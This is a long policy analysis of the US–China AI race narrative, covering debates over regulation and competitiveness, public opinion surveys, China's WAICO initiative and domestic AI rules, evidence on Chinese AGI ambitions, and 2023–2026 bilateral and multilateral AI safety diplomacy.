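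On the second assumption, Abiri cites research on environmental law that found generally small effects on competitiveness and some gains in innovation. He claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", which understates the role of cheaper batteries and, in BYD's case, Chinese subsidies. The research also concerns industries where a six-month delay is seldom ruinous. It gives reason to doubt that rules always do great harm, but it is little help in judging a particular AI rule.

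How much a rule reduces a company's lead over Chinese rivals depends heavily on whether it delays products or slows research. If a law requires a month of testing before each release, and a company continues its research during the test, every model comes out a month late, but the delay does not grow. A company with a six-month lead still has five months left. If a law instead slows research by a tenth, the company falls behind by 1.2 months every year and loses the same lead in five years, provided its Chinese rival keeps its own pace. SB 1047 was closer to the first kind of law, although a failed test could have delayed a model much longer. A limit on the rate of progress, such as the one Amodei proposed, would slow research by design. People who say that regulation in general will hand the race to China overlook this difference.

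Abiri's third objection is that unregulated AI is a threat to national security. In the short term it helps foreign governments carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually companies might release systems that nobody can control. A country gains nothing from being ahead in AI if its enemies can use its own products against it. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation" because each country that rushes ahead exposes every country to these threats.

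Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a similar argument about the armed forces in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They note that American engineers developed modern methods of risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000, and thought that in a democracy, society rather than engineers should decide how much risk to accept. They argue that the race with China has had the opposite effect, persuading officials to accept unreliable AI in military systems that an enemy could then exploit. The history shows that rivalry and strict standards can coexist, but reactors were only part of the nuclear competition, and the weapons programmes of the same period exposed workers and people near test sites to risks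 that civilian rules would not have allowed.

The defenders' best argument is that the two sides would not obey common rules equally. American companies mostly follow the law because courts enforce it. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party knows this and would make sure its own side ignored any common rules, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did with nuclear arms control. NIPP adds that China, which is behind in advanced models and chips, benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued in secret after the 1972 ban, supports the suspicion of cheating, but the INF Treaty, which had inspectors, shows that unequal obedience is not inevitable.

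The argument about racing China applies more to treaties and limits on AI progress than to ordinary safety rules. If an American company's model could help a terrorist make a virus, a law requiring safeguards protects Americans even if China has no such law. A rule for products sold in the United States also binds Chinese companies that sell there, though not the Chinese military, the rival that worries NIPP most.

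In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, the economic writer Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful chatbot in late 2022. Many Americans would have seen this as a national emergency, and few would have wanted to start by restraining their own companies. The example shows why leadership in AI matters to people who do not profit from it. In it, however, the United States is behind, whereas politicians now usually base their arguments on the country's lead.

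### Objections to the narrative itself

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early and influential case against describing AI development as a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of being in one and of somebody winning it. The talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful discussion of safety look like weakness and encourages rivals to expect the worst. The dangers they saw in a real race and in a victory were much the same as those Aschenbrenner's critics later raised. They recommended that researchers describe AI as a shared project for the benefit of all, and pointed out that such language could encourage cooperation.

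Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, concluding that the account of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar critique that the only real race to AGI is between companies headquartered mostly in the United States. These critics rely on Chinese plans and spending that emphasise economic uses of AI.

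Alvin Graylin, a researcher at the Asia Society, calls the competition with China real and the risks genuine. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he questions only the belief that the race ends at AGI and that whoever gets there first wins permanently. Someone who agrees with him can still want American companies to make better chips and models than Chinese ones, but loses the reason for treating every month of delay as a danger to the nation's survival.

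Calling the race a fiction is in tension with warning that it could become real. If American rhetoric and chip controls have pushed China towards racing, the narrative may have become accurate since critics first examined it, and the United States would have to respond to China as it now is. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays by British experts that the Bennett School of Public Policy announced in June 2026, avoids this problem. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling. They fear that it will narrow political choices and damage the values that the competition is supposed to protect. A government would damage those values if it abandoned privacy or public debate to defeat an authoritarian rival.

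In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of an AI arms race revives the "yellow peril", an old racist fear of Asians as a threat to Western civilization. In her view, such talk presents the United States and China as opposed civilizations and makes Chinese technology seem sinister because it is Chinese. Some of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with Beijing's policy. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against spying, which it ended after complaints that the program had made scientists of Chinese descent feel like suspects.

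Criticism of the Chinese government need not be racist, and many of its strongest critics are Chinese. Gusterson's work on nuclear weapons suggests testing whether a speaker judges both countries by the same standard. Someone who objects to AI surveillance by any government passes this test. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came closer to failing it in June 2026, when he called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain", as quoted in Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). If a speaker treats one country as good and the other as bad by nature, nothing either government does can change that judgment, and an agreement between them makes no sense.

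### Whether the public accepts the argument

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested arms-race messages on the public. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and divided them at random into four groups of about 500. One group served as a comparison, and each of the others read a different argument:

- a nationalist message, that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China;
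- a warning about war, that both countries might rush to use military AI they did not understand and could not control;
- an appeal to the common humanity of people in both countries.

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep from falling behind China, even if this worsened an arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of such a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

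The nationalist message did not significantly raise support for military investment, and the appeal to humanity did not significantly raise support for cooperation. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment. On average, respondents mildly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated. Many apparently saw no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating with it, although each statement mentioned a downside.

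The experiment is some evidence that choosing to appeal to "the nation" or to "humanity" does not easily change minds. Mentioning a concrete danger had more effect than either. But the experiment tested a single short text on people who had mostly never used an advanced AI system, and it measured views on military spending, not rules for companies. Hearing such appeals from trusted politicians for years might have more influence.

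Later surveys asked about rules directly. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent chose not far enough and 21 percent chose too far, but the question mentioned no tradeoff. Gallup (2025), in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, asked about a tradeoff between rules and speed. About four in five Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and about one in ten preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup conducted this survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that promotes American leadership in technology.

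About four in five people in the Gallup survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. About four in five also wanted rules that would slow AI down, so most Americans (at least about three in five) must have wanted both.

People can consistently hold both views. Some may doubt, as Abiri does, that the rules would make the country lose its lead. Some may think of leadership as having the most trustworthy AI as well as the most powerful. Others may accept a smaller lead in exchange for safety. However, Gallup did not tell respondents that China would overtake the United States, and support for rules would probably have been lower if it had. A question that asserted this would not be neutral, because the two sides dispute whether a given rule would have that effect.

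Opinions of this kind have limited influence on Congress if few people base their votes on them. Voters in 2026 have had more immediate concerns, and the Associated Press describes people in both parties who object to data centres because of their effects on farmland, water and electricity bills. Trump has kept supporting the centres while candidates from both parties distance themselves. Many residents who expect higher electricity bills have decided that the distant benefit of beating China is not worth the definite cost.

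## China's language of a shared future and its AI policy

The race narrative includes a claim about what China wants. Chinese leaders tell foreign audiences that all countries should share AI and govern it together. At home, they treat it as a source of national strength and require it to follow the Communist Party's political rules. People who have studied whether China is trying to build superintelligence first disagree, and neither message settles the question.

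### "A community with a shared future for mankind"

Chinese officials sum up their view of world order in the phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" ("community of common destiny" in older translations). Hu Jintao used it in 2012, and Xi Jinping made it a theme of his foreign policy from 2013. The Communist Party wrote it into its constitution in 2017, and the legislature added it to the state constitution in 2018. The idea is that countries now depend on one another too much for any of them to be safe or prosperous alone, so they should settle problems by consultation and share the gains.

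On security, China's language of a shared future sounds like the Palme Commission's. In July 2026 Xi objected to placing one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). But the commission attached specific demands to this principle, while China's language commits it to much less.

The members of China's "community with a shared future for mankind" are states. Under this doctrine, each government chooses its own political system and the others should not interfere. A Chinese citizen who objects to censorship therefore gets little help from the doctrine, despite being part of mankind. The common interest it describes also suits the Chinese government, as E. H. Carr would have expected.

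### What China offers other countries

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It is a short list of principles, including that AI should stay under human control and that developing countries should have a larger voice in governing it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two others in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), that countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they deploy AI and that they should develop it as a global public good under the United Nations.

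The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Xi was speaking a year after the first American chip controls, which were the obvious target. The principle doesn't serve only Chinese interests, since it would protect Brazil's access to chips as well as China's, but it would also remove the main obstacle to China's AI industry.

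Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a few days after the Trump administration published its own plan. He called for international cooperation on safety and for common technical standards. In *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu reads the two plans as rival bids for legitimacy. The contrast helped China, since the Trump administration was promising "global dominance" while China talked of solidarity.

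At the same conference Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Fudan University counts more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions at the event. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, and eight more had joined by early August. SESEC describes three priorities for the organization:

- training people and widening access to AI in developing countries;
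- matching countries that need AI applications with suppliers, and supporting freely available software;
- helping the United Nations carry out its existing plans for digital technology and development.

None of these would limit how powerful an AI system a member may build. WAICO's founding agreement aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but the organization's planned work mostly concerns access to the technology. This reflects what many members want. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian officials made a similar request at WAICO's first summit in Beijing and also called for action against the military use of AI.

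Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for AI applications run jointly with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. The training programme is small, averaging fewer than ten places a year for each of the more than a hundred developing countries. China can offer little computing power because it does not have enough advanced chips for its own companies. Its most valuable contribution may be the models that Chinese companies already let anyone download, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, praised at the conference.

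Guterres also gave the project some of the UN's authority. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and saying that every nation needs a seat at the table. However, WAICO is independent of the United Nations and is based in Shanghai.

Waico's membership is broad but uneven. The first 37 members included Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya, Russia, Iran and Myanmar. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country signed at the launch. India was also absent. A Chinese science exchange centre estimated that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and people, but their share of the world's people is closer to two-fifths, and over 40 percent of those people live in China.

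By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China's legislature had ratified the agreement. The Foreign Ministry announced the ratification in the second week of that month, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). A ministry spokesman said China was taking the lead in ratifying and would work to get the organization physically running. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date the agreement took effect and the date of the Russian government's decree approving it, so the effective date may apply only to Russia. WAICO has a treaty, members and a first summit, but has hardly begun its practical work.

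China has invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made the offer in the party newspaper People's Daily before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November. It also describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American project to secure supplies of AI and chips against China. China risked little by making the offer, since Washington was unlikely to enter an organization that China had founded and would host.

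WAICO is open to any state, unlike Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, so a government with a poor human rights record can join without changing how it uses AI on its own people. Many governments will prefer these terms, though their citizens may have reason not to.

Joining WAICO does not necessarily make a country a follower of China. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese standards. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and buys Chinese equipment may adopt Chinese technical rules without voting for them. But Turbov (2026) describes in *Beyond the AI arms race* how ASEAN countries engaged with the 2023 initiative without endorsing it, while also working with the United States on standards and with India on infrastructure. Indonesia and Malaysia, which have joined WAICO, have good reason to continue this approach.

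### National strength at home

In the 2017 plan that alarmed Washington, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also included military uses and set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030. Xinhua reported the industry's size as more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025. If the government still counts the industry in the same way, China met the target five years early.

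Later plans dealt more with using AI than with inventing it. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The government hopes they will raise productivity as the population ages and shrinks. A 2024 party resolution also called for China to overcome its dependence on foreign technology. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation.

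China's rules for AI companies put political requirements first. Since August 2023, anyone offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that might subvert state power or endanger national security. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2024 a national standards committee told developers to test their chatbots with at least 2,000 questions. The committee's list of 31 risks starts with violations of core socialist values.

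These rules do not cover research systems that a company keeps from the public, so they limit what a chatbot can tell people much more than how capable a company can make it. Chinese officials have begun to address the risks of more capable systems, and official guidance published in September 2025 discusses the risk that people could lose control of AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of preventing a loss of control, a leak of state secrets or the spread of forbidden opinions.

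Chinese regulation also complicates the argument of Americans who cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. Chinese developers have to satisfy government censors before they can offer a chatbot, yet Graylin estimates that their best models now trail American ones by two or three months, down from 12 to 14 months. Chinese companies might have caught up faster without censorship, and political censorship is a different burden from safety testing, so their progress does not show that regulation is harmless.

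Chinese scholars often combine the language of shared interests used abroad with the language of national interests used at home, so it would be too simple to call the first false and the second sincere. In the first issue of CGAIG's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a journal from a research centre at Fudan University, the university's president, Jin Li, writes of "the common future of humanity" and of Fudan's commitment to "serving national strategies". In the same issue, Li Yan, of a Chinese state think tank, acknowledges that national security can conflict with the public interest. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* describes the cooperative language as a blend of real conviction and diplomatic strategy. The same could be said of the Baruch Plan. In both cases, other governments had to consider what the proposal would require of the country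 proposing it. So far China has offered training, software and a place to meet, but has not given up anything in AI that it wanted to keep.

### *The Most Dangerous Fiction*

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race* (2025) makes the fullest case that China is not racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his argument that the story of a contest for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He accepts that the United States and China compete in AI as they do in other industries, but denies that China has organised its policy around reaching AGI first and turning it into lasting power.

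Ó hÉigeartaigh finds the theory behind the race plausible: AI may reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He worries that governments will disagree about whether that point is near. One group of officials may want to reach superintelligence first, while another thinks the idea is fantasy but supports many of the same measures for ordinary economic reasons. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

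Published policy supports his description of China. Transformer reports that the State Council's text for the AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies and did not let one country dominate the rest. The Five-Year Plan uses the Chinese term for AGI once, but the term can also mean "general-purpose AI". In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, write that most of the government's influential advisers think current methods are promising but probably insufficient for AGI.

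Official plans are limited evidence because a government need not publish its most ambitious project. Nobody could have learned of the Manhattan Project from American economic plans in 1943. A project to build superintelligence would be harder to hide because it would need enormous data centres. Transformer finds no concerted effort by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies control about 10 percent.

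But China is short of computing power, so its AI strategy is better evidence of what it can do than of what it wants. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths in industry, specialised data and mid-level talent. With fewer advanced chips and less money, Chinese companies would be unwise to rely entirely on building ever larger models. If these limits explain their strategy, more chips could change it. Their large requests for H200s show that they want more chips, although they may have meant to use many of them to run existing models for customers.

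Comparisons of investment support the same conclusion, but the size of the gap depends on which companies are compared. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Zhipu is small for a Chinese technology company. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. American companies are still spending far more, but the gap is smaller than the comparison with Zhipu suggests.

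Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and found that China's public statements and behavior did not obviously suggest it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also noted that Washington had not consistently acted as if it were in such a race, since it had repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. Their conclusion is not fully independent support because they, like Transformer, rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

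### Evidence that China is pursuing AGI

The leaders of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, have said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025 and superintelligence the ultimate goal that September. Such statements help attract investors and engineers, as they do for companies in California, but they still contradict the claim that only American companies are in a race to AGI, unless the race includes only companies with enough computing power to win.

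CSET accepts that China is ahead of the United States in putting AI to use, but maintains that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". The state supports several approaches, including large language models, systems modelled on the brain, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to AGI.

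If CSET is right, an American observer who looks only for giant data centres could miss part of the effort. Chinese policy makers would also not have to choose between practical uses and AGI, because a factory robot collects data from which more general systems might learn. But countries support many lines of research when they are unsure which will succeed. A crash programme would concentrate money and talent on one or two methods and set a deadline.

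Other signs suggest that Beijing regards AI as a strategic technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that the government warned AI leaders against travelling to the United States, where they might reveal secrets or face arrest. It also cites a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics. The state-owned Bank of China announced this financing for the whole industry, so it is not a budget for AGI.

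China's armed forces have their own reasons to want AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report that China is already building AI into its air defences and using language models in operations to influence opinion abroad. Foreign governments have good reason to worry about this, whatever China thinks of superintelligence. But a country can want better air defences without expecting an intelligence explosion, and the United States is doing similar work.

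The evidence on each side comes from different kinds of sources.

| Claim | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **National plans put the use of AI ahead of AGI** | Published government documents | Governments can keep their most ambitious projects secret |
| **Influential advisers doubt that AGI is near** | Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's reading of Chinese policy debates | They wrote in 2025, before much more capable models appeared |
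| **Chinese leaders think of AI as a practical tool** | Transformer's interviews with specialists, supported by official articles | The specialists work outside the government |
| **Chinese companies want to build AGI** | Public statements by their leaders | Ambitious goals attract money and staff |
| **The state supports several routes to AGI** | CSET's research on Chinese science | Support for research is not proof of a race |

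The evidence suggests that China wants to be a leading AI power and counts AGI among its long-term goals, but has no crash programme to reach superintelligence before the United States. It can pursue those goals by staying close behind. A Lowy Institute article describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and well placed to follow if an American company achieves superintelligence. Staying close would make any American lead brief, but it would also leave China able to race for superintelligence at any time.

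The conclusion could also become outdated quickly. Most of the evidence on Chinese thinking dates from 2025 and early 2026. Since then, China's minister of state security has warned about the hacking abilities of American models. The Chinese government regarded AI as the new electricity in 2025, but it may now see AI differently.

### How the race narrative is received in China

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. The most direct evidence that the narrative has affected China is a remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai in July 2025 that the American plan had hurt Chinese advocates of safety rules.

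The speaker is unnamed, and the remark reached readers through Sacks and then Transformer. Someone who wanted Americans to soften their language would also have had a reason to make the remark. The claim is believable, but no published Chinese policy shows the effect. Li Qiang released his Action Plan, which calls for cooperation on safety, at the same conference, and the official guidance on loss of control followed two months later. The American plan may have made the advocates' work harder without defeating them.

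Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a fuller criticism of the idea of an AI race under her own name in *Beyond the AI Race*. First, AI depends on supply chains, researchers and freely available software that cross borders, so one country's gain is not simply another's loss. Second, a race rewards speed and discourages countries from sharing information about dangers. Third, it leads each government to see even the other's precautions as hostile, which worsens the security dilemma between them.

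She adds a danger specific to AI. When a complex system fails, outsiders may be unable to tell whether someone intended it. If an AI agent run by an American company malfunctioned and shut down part of a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might mistake the accident for an attack and have very little time to decide how to respond. The more firmly they believed that the United States was out to defeat them, the more likely they would be to think the failure was deliberate.

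Xiao thinks the two governments trust each other too little for a grand agreement. She recommends small steps, such as exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint exercises that simulate an accident, agreement on the meaning of technical terms, and a way to communicate during an incident. The two countries could keep competing to build better systems while cooperating on these risks. Keeping competition and cooperation separate would be hard where the same knowledge serves both, since an owner who tests how well a model can attack a computer network also learns how useful it would be as a weapon.

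Xiao describes the race narrative as a problem in both countries but says little about the Chinese policies that make Americans suspicious, such as the military's use of AI. Her argument does not depend on China being blameless, because even a government that expects the worst of its rival has an interest in not mistaking a software failure for an act of war.

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. These students may one day hold influential positions in the country. Corvino and Li did not ask about American talk of an AI race, so the survey gives only indirect evidence of how such talk is received.

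The students were optimistic about AI. Eighty percent expected it to do more good than harm, and only about 17 percent agreed that it could eventually threaten the human race. Forty-three percent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 35 percent supported one. In American surveys from 2023, between 51 and 61 percent had supported a pause. Yet 85 percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61 percent disagreed that it would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Like the Americans in later polls, they wanted AI both to advance and to be regulated.

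The students' support for regulation and cooperation is harder to interpret because it matches official policy. The survey was anonymous, but respondents gave their account names on the messaging service WeChat to receive a small payment, and some may have chosen the safe answer, while others may have agreed with the government. The students' answers to another question suggest they were willing to be fairly frank. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risk concerned them most, the largest group, about 27 percent, chose surveillance and the loss of privacy.

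## Talks between governments on shared AI risks, 2023–2026

Since 2023 the United States and China have both publicly acknowledged that AI could endanger everyone. They first did so at large international summits, which produced broad, non-binding statements. In 2026 the two governments held bilateral talks and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. By early December neither had explained how the channel would work.

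### The AI summits

The first summit met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They presented this as a danger to all of humanity but committed only to studying the risks and writing their own policies, which they accepted might differ. On the second day, a smaller group of friendly governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before release.

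At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and told other governments not to build their AI systems with authoritarian partners. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

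More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration's commitments were voluntary, and much of it concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. This did not contradict the declaration, which created no global authority.

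### The United Nations and countries outside the rivalry

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Its first sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or address military AI.

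The Trump administration objected anyway. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members the following February, 117 countries approved them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Since the panel can only publish reports, the United States probably objected because it feared what the panel might lead to.

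Many countries outside the US–China rivalry have asked mainly for access to computing power, training for their engineers, and a voice in decisions they expect others to make for them. The United States and China both supported such requests in 2024, when China co-sponsored an American resolution in the UN General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI systems and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries with AI.

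Some governments also want rules for the military use of AI. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration on using it responsibly, but the United States and China did not. However, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting stronger international governance of military AI and a UN role in it.

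The Netherlands belongs to NATO and is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed an American bill that would further restrict sales of such machines to China, and said that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls. A country in this position can want international rules and still worry about China's armed forces. It gains little if the United States and China settle both questions without it.

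### The May summit in Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, and announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" with China. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the rivalry over technology.

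News of an agreement on AI came separately, first from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed in answer to a question that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo adds that the two "leading AI powers" should work together for the welfare of the international community. Neither side said what the talks would cover.

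Specialists disagreed about the value of the Beijing visit. CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* called the boards that the two countries set up to discuss trade and investment "a management device", and noted that advanced chips, AI and export controls seemed to be outside their scope. Fudan University was more hopeful, and thought the visit had brought AI into a more practical framework for discussion.

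By July, Chinese state media and commentators held that Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was losing its lead, especially after China had signed up 28 partner countries for its new AI organisation (Asia Times, 2026). Americans who opposed a slowdown suspected that China wanted talks because it was behind. Either belief can make a proposal for cooperation look like a trick.

### The September summit in Washington

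Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit. The Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but gives it only one sentence, after several on trade. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

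Choosing trade officials has advantages, because Bessent and He already met regularly and could reach their leaders quickly. But it ties AI safety to a relationship that has often broken down over tariffs, and the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. The Palme Commission advised governments in 1982 to keep arms talks separate from their other disputes.

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. He told Trump that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control and serves the well-being of the people", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The next day the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November.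 China announced much the same in a shorter statement.

Trump then told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added that a country in the lead does not "open it up". By his account, the talks would involve no slowdown and little sharing of technology. In his public remarks, Xi had asked for human control, not for a slowdown or shared technology. Every government supports human control, but this commits them to nothing until the term is defined.

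Kratsios set another limit, writing that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both governments had agreed to the meetings, but Guo, on the Chinese side, wanted them to lead toward global governance. In The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), he calls the dialogue a pathway to AI "for good and for all" and repeats China's support for a central UN role.

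### The name "Super Intelligence"

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it means fake. He began calling AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and the White House said he and Xi had agreed to use the new name. Two days after the summit, Guo still spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Xinhua also used "AI" in its reports of the leaders' next meeting. Either the White House overstated the agreement or China did not consider it binding.

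The talks' new name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is easy to misunderstand. Trump uses the term for every AI system, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability. The announcement mentions only "risks and benefits", but readers might think from the name that the two presidents are negotiating limits on machines that could escape human control.

The confusion can also affect domestic politics. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November to ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She meant future systems beyond human control, but as the administration uses the term, a ban on Super Intelligence would cover all AI.

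### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two governments to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of AI. He had earlier suggested that future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

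He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Those differences complicate exchanging test methods, because the same tests can guide work on cyberweapons.

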